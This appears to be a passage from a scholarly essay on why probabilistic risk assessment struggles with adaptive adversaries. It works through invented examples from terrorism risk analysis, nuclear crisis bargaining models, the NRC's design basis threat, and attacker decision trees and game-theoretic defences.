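Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with several small invented cases. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too likely to fail. The attacker therefore carries out the third, so the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero.

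Under this rule, the defender cannot publish a correct ranking. If the defender moves the third attack to the top, the attacker will choose whichever attack is now third. But a defender who knows the rule can still predict the attack with certainty, as long as the prediction stays private. The case depends on the attacker seeing the analysis and using it in a particular way. DHS classified its results, so terrorists could not look up the ranking, though they might have guessed part of it from the defences the government bought.

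In a companion case, the ranking is self-fulfilling because the attacker, who has no idea which attack would work, chooses whichever one the defender rates most likely to succeed. Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would then be just as accurate as one from experts. It would predict the choice of attack equally well, but not whether the attack succeeds, which still depends on guards, locks and the attacker's skill. A defender who knew this could even rank a nearly harmless attack first so that the attacker would choose it.

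### Waiting for a good day

Another of Brown and Cox's attackers never sees the defender's analysis. Conditions at the target vary, and the attacker strikes only on a day when the chance of success reaches some minimum. A patient attacker sets the minimum high and waits longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the daily chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

| Attacker's minimum | Average wait | Share of attacks that succeed |
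|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 50 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 75 per cent |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 95 per cent |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 99.5 per cent |

An inspector who tested the target on randomly chosen days would find an average vulnerability of 50 per cent, whichever attacker it faced. An attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is at least 0.9 will strike on one day in ten. Multiplying 0.1 by the inspector's 0.5 gives a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack on a given day, but the true figure is 9.5 per cent, because the attacks that happen succeed 95 per cent of the time. This result assumes that the attacker can tell a good day from a bad one, whereas the timing of a storm does not depend on the state of the sea wall. The formula gives the right answer if the second factor is the success rate of attacks that happen, but to estimate that rate the analyst has to know how the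 attacker decides when to strike.

Brown and Cox add a version in which the attacker reads the defender's estimate of vulnerability and sets the minimum at half of it. They present this as another self-defeating prediction, because the estimate is always twice the value that triggers an attack. But the average success rate is higher than the minimum, because many attacks happen on days when the chance of success is well above it. Suppose the defender publishes an estimate of two thirds, so the attacker sets the minimum at one third. With the daily chances used in the table, attacks then succeed two thirds of the time on average, as the defender predicted. An opponent's reading of the analysis makes every published answer wrong in some cases, such as the five ranked attacks, but not in all of them.

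### Two plans and one budget

The most detailed case also does not depend on a leaked analysis. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know at the start that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, cutting the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000. Splitting the budget cuts the deaths to 200,000 whichever plan succeeds.

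Plan B is twice as likely to work, so a simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose it and recommends spending everything against B. Brown and Cox then suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead with B. There is a 40 per cent chance that the answer is no, and the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

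- defending B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives, because it also helps when the attacker turns to A. The attacker does not respond to the defence in this case. The entire difference comes from the assumption that the attacker will learn something before choosing, which the simple analysis ignored.

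Learning matters only if it can change the choice. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research that would move the estimate for B to either 40 or 80 per cent, and the estimate for A to 25 or 35 per cent. B is still the better plan whatever the attacker finds, so defending B alone is right after all. In a third version, the attacker can find out for certain whether each plan would work, and picks A if both would. Working out the expected deaths for all three versions gives:

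| What the attacker can learn | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected deaths if only B is defended | Expected deaths if the defence is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A can therefore be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, all consistent with what the defender knew at the start. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means splitting it. This hedge would double the expected deaths if the attacker could learn nothing decisive. DHS had argued that real terrorists know much less about their options than its critics supposed, which is a reason to take the first row seriously.

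A defender could instead put a probability on what the attacker can learn. If only the first two rows are possible, defending B alone is better when the first row's probability is above 37.5 per cent and splitting is better when it is below, but few defenders would know which was the case.

The vulnerabilities have to change along with the attack probabilities. An attacker who has checked B uses it only when it will work, so its success rate, given an attack, rises from 0.6 to 1. An analyst who updated the attack probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 but kept the old vulnerabilities would expect 480,000 deaths without any defence, instead of the correct 720,000.

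Brown and Cox wrongly claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that an attacker who finds that neither would work may not attack at all. Attacks do become rarer in this example, but every one that happens succeeds. Without defences, the expected deaths are 720,000 when the attacker can research both plans, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can learn nothing decisive.

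### Elite and ordinary attackers

In the last of their cases, Brown and Cox give the defender plenty of data. Records of more than 2,000 past attacks show that type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B only 11 per cent. The defender can afford to strengthen defences against one type, and A looks like the obvious choice. The attackers know something that the records leave out, which is who carried out each attack:

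| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50 per cent) | 10 of 11 (91 per cent) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5 per cent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 per cent) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46 per cent) | 110 of 1,011 (11 per cent) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the combined figures only because the elite attackers nearly always used it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If stronger defences against A drove everyone to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 to 49 per cent, rather than fall to the 11 per cent a defender would expect from the combined figures.

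The same reversal can occur with machines. One make of valve may look worse than another because engineers install it in hotter pipes. Unlike valves, though, the attackers in this case change their behaviour when the defences change. The result depends on two assumptions: the defender's records omit a fact that affects success, and the attackers switch to the other type of attack.

The predicted increase also depends on the success rates staying the same after the switch. Elite attackers used type B only 11 times, although it nearly always worked. They may have saved it for unusually good opportunities, in which case a thousand type B attacks might succeed much less often than the first 11 did. Brown and Cox have good reason to say that the combined figures cannot predict the effect of a new defence, but their own figures for each group may not predict it either.

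### Knowledge the analyst lacks

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. Judging by the quotations in the rejoinder, they accused the critics of repackaging limitations that Ezell and his colleagues had already identified. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they assess attack probabilities, and they objected that nobody had proved that methods suited to toy examples would work on the scale of a real terrorism assessment.

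Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, were right about the toy examples. Ezell had made a general claim, which even one small counterexample is enough to refute. The toy examples do not show how often the problem arises in practice, and neither side had evidence about that.

On the "obvious fact", Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. A defender who has never heard of the elite group cannot allow for it by thinking harder about the terrorists' point of view. More formally, they argued that if the attacker can distinguish situations that look identical to the defender, what the defender knows may not determine the attacker's probabilities. That is true, but the defender can still assign a probability. Before the attacker checks plan B, the defender cannot know the answer, but can say there is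 a 60 per cent chance it will be yes, as long as the defender knows that the attacker will check. An unknown elite group is a more serious problem because, as with an accident sequence that nobody put in the reactor tree, the defender does not know there is a question to ask.

The two sides also argued over how good expert forecasts are. Brown and Cox had cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert probabilities for political events and conflicts tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell found it "aloof" to say this of intelligence analysts, and pointed to a military programme for forecasting crises that required 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox answered with an evaluation of that programme. The programme's models could come close to the target largely by predicting that next year would be like this year, which is right most of the time but misses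 every conflict that starts or ends. An analyst deciding where to put new defences mainly needs to know about those changes. This evidence is a reason to distrust confident attack probabilities, but Tetlock's forecasters were not ranking terrorist methods by technical difficulty, which may be an easier task.

### A probability for each defence

Brown and Cox's examples prove that an attack probability can mislead if the analyst holds it fixed while the defences or the attacker's information change, but not that it is impossible to give a probability. In the two-plan case, the recommendation to split the defence comes from multiplying an attack probability by a vulnerability and a number of lives. The only correction is that the probabilities allow for what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox write that analysts can model the attacker's future information, for instance with decision trees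 or game trees, and that they object to leaving it out. The example of the five ranked attacks supports a stronger conclusion, but only about published rankings and attackers who follow certain rules.

Ezell accepts much of this in proposing to reassess the probabilities after each new defence, but that is too late. A government choosing between two defences has to know how attackers would respond to each before it spends the money, so the analyst needs a separate set of attack probabilities for every option. Ten optional measures make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the 2006 assessment already used more than 3,000 probability distributions for a single baseline. No panel of specialists could supply all those numbers by judgement. They would have to come from some model of how the attacker decides, which is what the committee meant by making the probability an output.

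An analyst can usually use one failure rate for a pump across all the options. Terrorists differ fundamentally from machines in this respect, although the analyst's probabilities depend on present knowledge in both cases.

A second committee took a similar view of the formula. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to organize information about risk, but found their product inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. Analysts could in principle account for links between the three factors by multiplying probabilities that reflect those links. The committee saw no similarly simple way to represent feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

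The same formula works much better for floods. The threat is the river's flow, which hydrologists can estimate from decades of records, and the vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails at a given water level. People do respond to levees, because better protection encourages building on the flood plain, so the next flood that gets through does more damage. But the river's flow does not depend on which levee is weakest, and analysts can compare their predictions with the floods that follow. The National Research Council judged the department's models of natural hazards close to the state of the art. It found none of the department's methods for terrorism adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether their results were valid or reliable.

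## Deterrence as a contest over risk

A terrorist group hides its plans and hopes that the defender guesses wrong. Two nuclear-armed governments in a crisis also choose their actions in light of each other's, but each wants the other to notice what it does. They move troops, raise alert levels and make speeches to change each other's beliefs about how far they will go. One of them may make the crisis more dangerous on purpose, because a danger to both can frighten the other into giving way. Nobody at a reactor has a similar reason to raise the chance of an accident.

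### Rocking the boat

If two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither can convincingly threaten to start an all-out war over a disputed city, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling (1980), in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter first published in 1960, proposed that a state can instead do something that might lead to war even if neither side wants one. Similarly, nobody believes a passenger in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both people aboard unless the other one rows, but starting to rock the boat is more persuasive because the boat might tip over.

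Schelling's ideal device for this purpose was a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, each time with a known chance of setting off total war, until the other side meets the owner's demands. The owner cannot stop it and never has to decide to fight. The daily chance has to be small because the box endangers both sides from the moment it starts, and a box that was certain to go off on the first day would leave the other side no time to comply.

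Governments have no such box, but they can send an armoured column towards Berlin or bring a new kind of weapon into a limited war. Schelling pointed out that a government has to raise the risk by acting in ways that leave both sides less sure of keeping control, not merely by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The risk then comes from false alarms, misunderstandings, panic, mechanical failures, and even which advisers happen to be in the room. Many of these could appear on a fault tree. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom. Neither the climber nor the onlookers can tell exactly how great the risk of slipping is.

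### Bidding with risk

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned this idea into a formal model. The longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is to get out of control, and each state decides when to quit. Let w be the value of winning, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. A state that was sure to win by running a risk r would accept that risk if

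w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is the state's resolve:

R = (w + s)/(w + d)

Powell treats the crisis as an auction in which the states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to run more risk wins, but both run the level of risk at which the loser quits. If both know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at once, since bidding would expose it to danger with no prospect of winning. A crisis therefore develops only when the states are uncertain which of them is more resolute. The chance of disaster is highest when this is hard to tell, and it falls once one side is clearly more resolute.

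States in this model usually stop well short of their limits. When each thinks it equally likely that the other's resolve is above or below 10 per cent, a state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Taking more risk would make the opponent somewhat more likely to yield, but would not guarantee it.

Some historians objected that leaders in real crises are reluctant to take risks. Powell replied that leaders in the model are reluctant too, and cited the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg found that leading officials believed war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some of that risk, and used it to influence Soviet choices. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, later modelled the same crisis as a game in which both sides make choices over time.

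This makes the rate of nuclear crises hard to estimate from history, for two reasons. Disputes in which one side was plainly more determined may never have become crises, so they are missing from the record. The rate will also change when the balance of resolve becomes clearer or less clear, even if the weapons and warning systems stay the same. Powell warned that the relatively calm decades after 1962 are a poor guide to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. Resolve is also hard to measure, because a state in the model does better when others think it is tough and so has a reason to look tougher than it is.

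### Safer steps, and more of them

An invented crisis shows what this can do to a risk estimate. Winning is worth 1 to a state, conceding is worth 0, and disaster is worth minus 9. Powell's formula gives it a resolve of (1 + 0)/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Each step of escalation carries a chance q of an accident that starts a nuclear war, so the total risk after n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a risk of 2 per cent per step, the state can take five steps, but a sixth would push the total risk over 10 per cent. Engineers then improve the warning systems, which halves the risk to 1 per cent per step.

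| Accident risk per step | Steps the state can take | Total risk after those steps | Total risk after only five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 5 | 9.6 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 | 9.6 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 21 | 10.0 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

Each step is now half as dangerous, but the state can take twice as many, so the total risk stays near 9.6 per cent. An analyst who treated the number of steps as fixed would use the last column and wrongly report that the engineers had roughly halved the danger. Nalebuff (1986) proved a more general version of this offsetting effect in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*. As Powell summarizes it, the risk that states run does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous, because they quit sooner when the danger builds faster.

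The example assumes that the state goes as far as its resolve allows and is sure to win when it gets there, whereas Powell's states usually stop earlier. It also assumes that the state knows the accident risk of each step, always has another step available, and faces no downside from a step except that risk. Finally, it assumes that the state sets its limit at the start and keeps to it. A state that reconsidered after five safe steps would no longer count the risk it had already survived. If it then believed that the opponent was about to yield, it might accept a further risk of up to 10 per cent.

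### When safety work still lowers the total

The engineers' work would reduce the total risk in some cases where these assumptions don't hold. If the opponent always gives in after five steps, the state never takes the extra steps and the total falls to 4.9 per cent. If each step also brings a loss of 0.05 in money, casualties or political support, the state can take four steps at the old accident risk and six at the new one, and the total falls from 7.8 to 5.9 per cent.

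Safety work also helps when leaders underestimate the danger. If they believe each step carries a 1 per cent risk and the true figure is 2 per cent, they will take ten steps and run a total risk of 18 per cent. Bringing the true figure down to 1 per cent nearly halves that total. But leaders who wrongly believe an improvement has worked may take more steps and nearly double the total risk. Kennedy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes near Cuba, so at least part of the danger in 1962 was not a risk he had chosen.

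Accidents outside a crisis are a simpler case because they put no useful pressure on anyone. If replacing a faulty relay makes an accidental missile launch less likely, governments have little reason to offset that reduction by taking more risks elsewhere.

Some of the risk in a crisis may come from the leaders themselves, and better radar would not reduce that part. McDermott and a co-author argue that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience, and that neither side can be sure what the other's leader is thinking or feeling.

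In Powell's first model, each state decides only when to stop. In his later model, a challenger can also use more military power, but doing so raises the risk. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, takes a different approach, in which neither side makes any further choices once a conventional war has begun. The defender decides beforehand how strong its conventional forces will be, which sets its chance p of winning. An evenly matched war lasts longer and leaves more time for accidents. If n is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α determines how fast wars end by conventional means, then

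P(nuclear exchange) = n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)])

If, for example, α = 1 and n = 0.2, an even fight has a 4.8 per cent chance of going nuclear. That chance falls to 1.8 per cent if the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Halving n in the even fight cuts the chance to 2.4 per cent. Once the war has started, safer equipment therefore reduces the risk by almost as much as an engineer would expect, because neither side can use the improvement to stay in the war longer.

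The risk of nuclear accidents may affect whether there is a war. When that risk is lower, both sides find a conventional war less frightening, so a challenger may then attack and a defender may be more willing to resist. Schram finds that accident risk can reduce or increase the conventional forces a defender needs, depending on which effect is stronger. It can also push states towards quick, forceful action, which he suggests may help explain the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. His model describes how accident risk shapes decisions and does not estimate the probability of a nuclear war.

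Missile defence changes the damage a disaster would do, not its probability. If a system prevents a fraction e of the expected damage, Powell replaces d in the formula for resolve with (1 − e)d. With the payoffs of the invented crisis, a system that prevents half the damage raises the state's resolve from 10 to 18 per cent, and one that prevents 90 per cent raises it to 53 per cent.

Powell considers a confrontation between the United States and a small state with greater resolve. Without defences, the United States mostly stays out, so there is little danger. With fairly good defences, it intervenes more often and holds out longer, and it becomes less clear who will back down. The chance of a nuclear attack on the United States therefore rises at first, and it falls below its original level only when the defences are almost perfect. The chance that a weapon gets through also rises at first.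 This happens even though nobody in the model overestimates the defences. The United States gets more of what it wants on average and accepts more danger in return. A reactor analyst, by contrast, would not expect adding a stronger containment building to a reactor model to make core melts more frequent.

### Failure without a broken part

Bargaining models still treat each government as a single decision-maker. Toton and Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, question whether anyone can calculate the risk by adding up the failures of people and machines. They distinguish a complicated system, such as a Swiss watch, from a complex one, in which interactions between the parts can give a small cause a disproportionate effect. The whole may then behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts, a property they call emergence.

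They give two examples from 1962. In August, two months before the Cuban crisis, the crew of an American B-52 carrying nuclear weapons made a navigation error over Alaska. They flew about 1,300 miles and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before staff at a radar station told them to turn. On 26 October, at the height of the crisis, the Air Force launched a test missile from Vandenberg in California at 4 a.m. Crews there were preparing other missiles for war, and officials in Washington did not know about the launch. Soviet observers could have mistaken it for the start of an attack, though nobody knows whether they saw it.

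Toton and Scouras conclude that deterrence could fail even if none of its individual parts failed. They compare this to an airliner lost through a series of pilot decisions that each seemed rational. At Vandenberg, the missile flew and the local command ran an authorized test. Toton and Scouras count the launch as a human error, but the danger came largely from running an ordinary test during a crisis.

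Strategy can produce the same pattern without any accident. The National Academies describe a possible chain of threats between India and Pakistan. India threatens a rapid invasion to deter Pakistan from sponsoring terrorist attacks. Pakistan threatens to use short-range nuclear weapons to deter the invasion, and India threatens an all-out nuclear strike to deter that. If one terrorist attack goes ahead and both governments carry out their threats, the result is a full nuclear war. Each government adopted its threat in response to the other's, so the probabilities of the steps are not independent.

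The argument from emergence proves less than Toton and Scouras suggest. They call it "incontrovertible" that the probability of failure is an emergent property, but a reactor's core-melt frequency also depends on how the parts fit together, and analysts can calculate it with a fault tree. An analyst who thought of the Vandenberg launch could put it in a fault tree too. The harder problem is that nobody may think of it. Toton and Scouras say only that such failures cannot be ruled out in advance, and do not show how much of the risk comes from them.

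Toton and Scouras also lack a working alternative. Their most successful example of a complex system is slime mould, whose separate cells start moving together when food runs out. A pair of equations showed how this movement could arise from ordinary cells following a chemical they all produce, after biologists had looked in vain for special cells that directed the others. No comparable equations exist for the behaviour of presidents and generals. Toton and Scouras acknowledge that a more detailed model of deterrence might give less certain predictions, and that a model of an event that has never occurred cannot be properly validated. They recommend starting with simple models and trying them on the close calls of 1962.

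In his closing assessment, Scouras is no more confident in the other methods. Case studies show how weapons might come into use, but historians disagree about them and the future may not resemble the past. Formal expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining specialists' probability judgements, can reduce bias, but past studies of deterrence failure have not used it, and it cannot supply knowledge the experts lack. He considers PRA far less mature where people adapt to each other and nobody can list their possible decisions in advance. He also doubts calculations that compound a constant yearly risk over many decades, as Hellman does with his 1 per cent, because the world changes too fast to justify projections beyond about ten years.

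However, he considers even a very wide range useful. If a careful analysis shows that the probability of war could be high or low, officials have a good reason not to assume that it is low.

### Narrow questions and missing analyses

In 2023, a National Academies committee similarly thought that analysts could make more progress on limited questions than on the overall risk of nuclear war. Examples include whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, or how likely a border sensor is to detect a given amount of radiation. These questions resemble the reactor problems for which engineers developed PRA. The committee also reviewed game theory for wider questions, but warned that its results depend on knowing what adversaries know, want and have.

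It also concluded that decision-makers may find relative risks more useful than absolute ones. That is sound advice for choosing between two detectors but less reliable in a crisis, as the invented example shows. An analyst who assumed five steps would be right about the total before the engineers started but wrong about the benefit of their work, which is a relative risk. The policy comparisons by Barrett and colleagues had the same limitation.

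A second report from the National Academies in 2024 acknowledges that reducing American vulnerabilities can affect what adversaries do. Few government analyses seem designed to account for this. The committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking agencies how they assess nuclear risks, and found many studies of specific threats and weaknesses but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. For long-standing reasons of oversight, intelligence agencies do not analyse how foreign governments interact with American plans, so different people study an adversary's intentions and how American choices might change them.

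One exception is a tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Every day, its analysts update a qualitative assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary, and the commander sends a summary to the secretary of defense each week. Officials briefed the president on the assessments at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. The analysts consider an adversary's goals, psychology and reasoning, and watch how it reacts to American exercises and statements.

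That is closer to Powell's contest than to a reactor study, but the tool's official scope excludes minor conflicts and accidental or inadvertent launches. In Schelling's account, a small conflict is dangerous mainly because it could lead to an accident. The committee also found that the methods it saw did not emphasize scenarios in which each side responds to the other. It recommended sharing the assessment more widely so that other experts could criticize it.

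### Using the tree without its total

In Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Hellman replies to such doubts that PRA can reveal routes to nuclear war that might otherwise escape attention, such as the U-2 straying into Soviet airspace in 1962. Scouras agrees, and adds that even an incomplete list of steps helps experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who put the risk of war at 0.1 and 1 per cent may accept the same chain of events and differ only over whether a president would believe a warning.

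The Vandenberg launch is another case. An event tree for the crisis would need to include events that Soviet observers might mistake for an attack, and a missile launched from a base that was arming other missiles is an obvious one. Suspending test launches during an alert would address this risk and give up little bargaining power, since Washington did not know about the launch and was not using it to pressure Moscow.

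A comparison can be reliable even when the estimate of total risk is poor in cases like this one, where the change removes a danger that neither side was using as a threat. Comparisons are much less reliable for missile defences, alert levels or anything else that affects how hard a government is willing to push. A tree could still estimate the accident risk of each step in the invented crisis and identify its causes. But the number of steps, like a terrorist's choice of attack, has to be estimated with a model of what each side wants and believes.

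## Methods that model the opponent's decision

A small invented example shows how much such a model can change the advice. An attacker can try attack A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or attack B, which succeeds with probability 0.5. To the attacker, a success is worth 1, a failure 0, and not attacking 0.2. The attacker usually picks the best option but sometimes picks a worse one, following what economists call a logit rule:

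P(option) = e^(λ × value of that option) ÷ the sum of the same term for every option

Here λ is the attacker's sensitivity to differences in value. When λ is zero, every option is equally likely, and when it is very large, the attacker almost always chooses the best one. With λ = 10, the attacker chooses A with probability 0.72, B with probability 0.27, and hardly ever stays at home. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.57.

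Now the defender cuts A's chance of success to 0.2. An analyst who kept the attack probabilities fixed would report that the overall chance had fallen to 0.28. But A is now no better for the attacker than not attacking, so the attacker chooses B with probability 0.91. The overall chance therefore falls only to 0.46, and the actual reduction is about a third of the predicted reduction.

Suppose the same money could instead cut each attack's chance of success to 0.35. With fixed attack probabilities, this looks worse than protecting A alone, with an overall chance of 0.35 instead of 0.28. If the attacker can switch, it is much better, at 0.31 instead of 0.46. A defender who relies on the fixed probabilities would therefore buy the wrong defence.

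### Leaving out the chance of an attack

The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to drop the attack probability and calculate the risk given an attack, which is the vulnerability multiplied by the consequence. Nuclear regulators eventually did something similar. Many people had asked Rasmussen's team to examine sabotage, but the team left it out of the totals because it had no attack probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote that the same difficulty applied to sabotage of "any target". The team believed that a saboteur would find it hard to cause an accident that harmed many people, but it did not calculate how hard.

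About ten years later, an NRC review of PRA found that nobody had yet estimated the risk of sabotage, mainly for the same reason. Analysts had occasionally used PRA techniques more narrowly, to identify a plant's vital areas and study how intruders might get into them.

The invented plant with two pumps has two minimal cut sets, the power supply alone and the two pumps together. A saboteur has to disable everything in at least one of them, so guards who can reliably protect the power supply and either pump will prevent the sabotage, however often anyone attacks. Although the list of cut sets would help a saboteur choose targets, the owner can also use it to decide which rooms to lock.

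The NRC decides how strong the guards must be by specifying an opponent, called the design basis threat. Its rules describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. Details such as the size of the attacking force are secret. Plant owners must be able to defeat this opponent, and mock attackers test the guards at each plant about every three years. The rules set no annual frequency for a real attack. In some assessments of AI systems, evaluators likewise assume that a system intends harm and examine only whether it could succeed.

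In the invented example, this approach correctly favours defending against both attacks over protecting A alone. If the analyst assumes that an attacker will find the weakest point, protecting A alone lowers the attacker's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5, whereas the other defence lowers it to 0.35, whichever attack is chosen.

But risk given an attack puts the same weight on an attack nobody wants to make as on one a group is already planning. The owner also can't use it to compare spending on guards with spending on a better pump, because the pump's benefit is a reduction in risk per year. The analyst can at least calculate a break-even attack frequency, though somebody still has to judge whether attacks are more frequent than that. For example, a stronger fence that costs 2 million dollars a year and would cut the expected damage from an attack by 400 million is worth buying if attacks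 come more often than once in 200 years.

Choosing the specified threat also involves a judgement about likelihood. Regulators who require guards to defeat a small armed group, but not an army, have decided that an army is too unlikely to plan for. Early reactor safety engineers made the same kind of judgement when they chose which accidents were credible.

### The attacker's decision tree

An analyst can try to work out the probability of an attack from the attacker's point of view. Attackers can adapt to the defence, as Parnell, Smith and Moxley note in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). An attacker's decision tree represents the attacker's moves as choices and everything else as chance. The analyst estimates what each outcome is worth to the attacker, then works backward from the ends of the branches to find the option with the highest expected value.

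An early version by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, from 2002, made each attack's probability proportional to its expected value for the attacker. In the invented example, where the values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives A a probability of 46 per cent. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that an attacker who wants the highest expected value would always choose the best option.

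Another weakness of the rule is that its probabilities depend on where the scale of values starts. Adding 1 to all three values does not change which option the attacker prefers or by how much, but it lowers the probability of A from 46 to 37 per cent. The logit rule does not have this problem, but it requires the analyst to choose a sensitivity.

Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest (2018), in *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use*, applied an attacker's tree to nuclear war. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their scenario, Red, a nuclear power, considers invading an ally of Blue, another nuclear power. Red decides whether to mobilize and then whether to attack. If the attack stalls, Red can send more troops, use a tactical nuclear weapon or withdraw. The tree treats Blue's responses as chance events, with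 the probabilities that Red would assign to them. For example, if Red mobilizes, it expects a 10 per cent chance that Blue will mobilize fully, a 60 per cent chance that Blue will mobilize partially, and a 30 per cent chance that Blue will not mobilize.

The numbers came from interviews with one specialist in deterrence policy, Jacek Durkalec, who stood in for Red's leader. To find out what Red cares about, Edmunds and his colleagues asked him to compare pairs of outcomes until he had no preference between them. He considered a moderate loss of credibility at home as bad as 12,500 military casualties. From such answers they calculated how much weight Red gives to each kind of loss:

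| Loss to Red | Equivalent military casualties | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 military casualties | 100,000 | 0.571 |
| Complete loss of credibility at home | 25,000 | 0.143 |
| Largest loss of credibility abroad | 20,000 | 0.114 |
| Risking nuclear escalation | 30,000 | 0.171 |

Red's loss at the end of each branch is the weighted sum of the four, and Red chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. Doing nothing also carries a loss, because Red starts with a credibility loss at home of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the table's conversion rate, that is as bad as 7,500 casualties, so Red will mobilize if it expects to lose less than that by mobilizing.

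"Risking nuclear escalation" means firing a second nuclear weapon. A leader who considered a second shot much worse than 30,000 casualties would behave very differently, and no one can interview the real leader to find out. Edmunds and colleagues regarded the weights as the most speculative of the model's 80 variables, so they solved the tree for a grid of possible weights and counted how often each choice was best.

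They did this for a late stage of the war, when Red has broken through but Blue has sent more troops and stopped the advance. Using a nuclear weapon was Red's best choice in only about 0.2 per cent of the combinations. If Blue had a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, the share of combinations in which Red sent more troops grew by about 8 per cent, and the share in which Red withdrew shrank by a similar amount. If Blue had no nuclear weapons at all, the change was about 12 per cent. Red did not become more likely to use a nuclear weapon in either case.

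The 0.2 per cent is a share of combinations, and it would be the probability of nuclear use only if every combination were equally plausible. The analysts represented the no-first-use policy by setting Red's estimate of the probability that Blue would strike first to zero, so the result for that policy depends on Red completely believing Blue's promise.

Red withdrew more often when Blue had only submarine-launched ballistic missiles, because these are very likely to reach their targets. But the model left out whether Blue would be more reluctant to use them. Removing Blue's low-yield submarine missile and sea-launched cruise missile made no difference, because Blue had similar weapons left and the model left out features such as whether Red could see Blue move a weapon into place as a signal.

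Analysts enter the probabilities for Blue's choices in the tree, as in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, where analysts entered the terrorist's. Blue does not reconsider its response when Red's plans change. Edmunds and colleagues describe the tree as a simplified approach to a difficult game.

### Games with two players

Game theory models both sides as making choices. The analyst lists each side's options and estimates the value of every combination to each side. If the attacker can see the defence before acting, the analyst finds the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that reply does the least harm.

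In the invented example, suppose the defender can reduce the two success probabilities by a total of 0.4, divided in any way. Protecting only A leaves B at 0.5, and protecting only B leaves A at 0.6. The best division takes 0.25 off A and 0.15 off B, which leaves both at 0.35, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

Sometimes the defence cannot be divided and the attacker cannot see it. Suppose the defender has one patrol, which lowers the success probability of whichever attack it guards against by 0.4. The defender should send it to A with probability 5/8 and to B with probability 3/8, so that either attack has a 35 per cent chance of success. The attacker should choose A half the time, because any other proportion would let the defender do better by moving the patrol. These two rules form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its rule alone. The attack probability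 of one half is an output of the calculation, as the National Research Council had wanted for bioterrorism.

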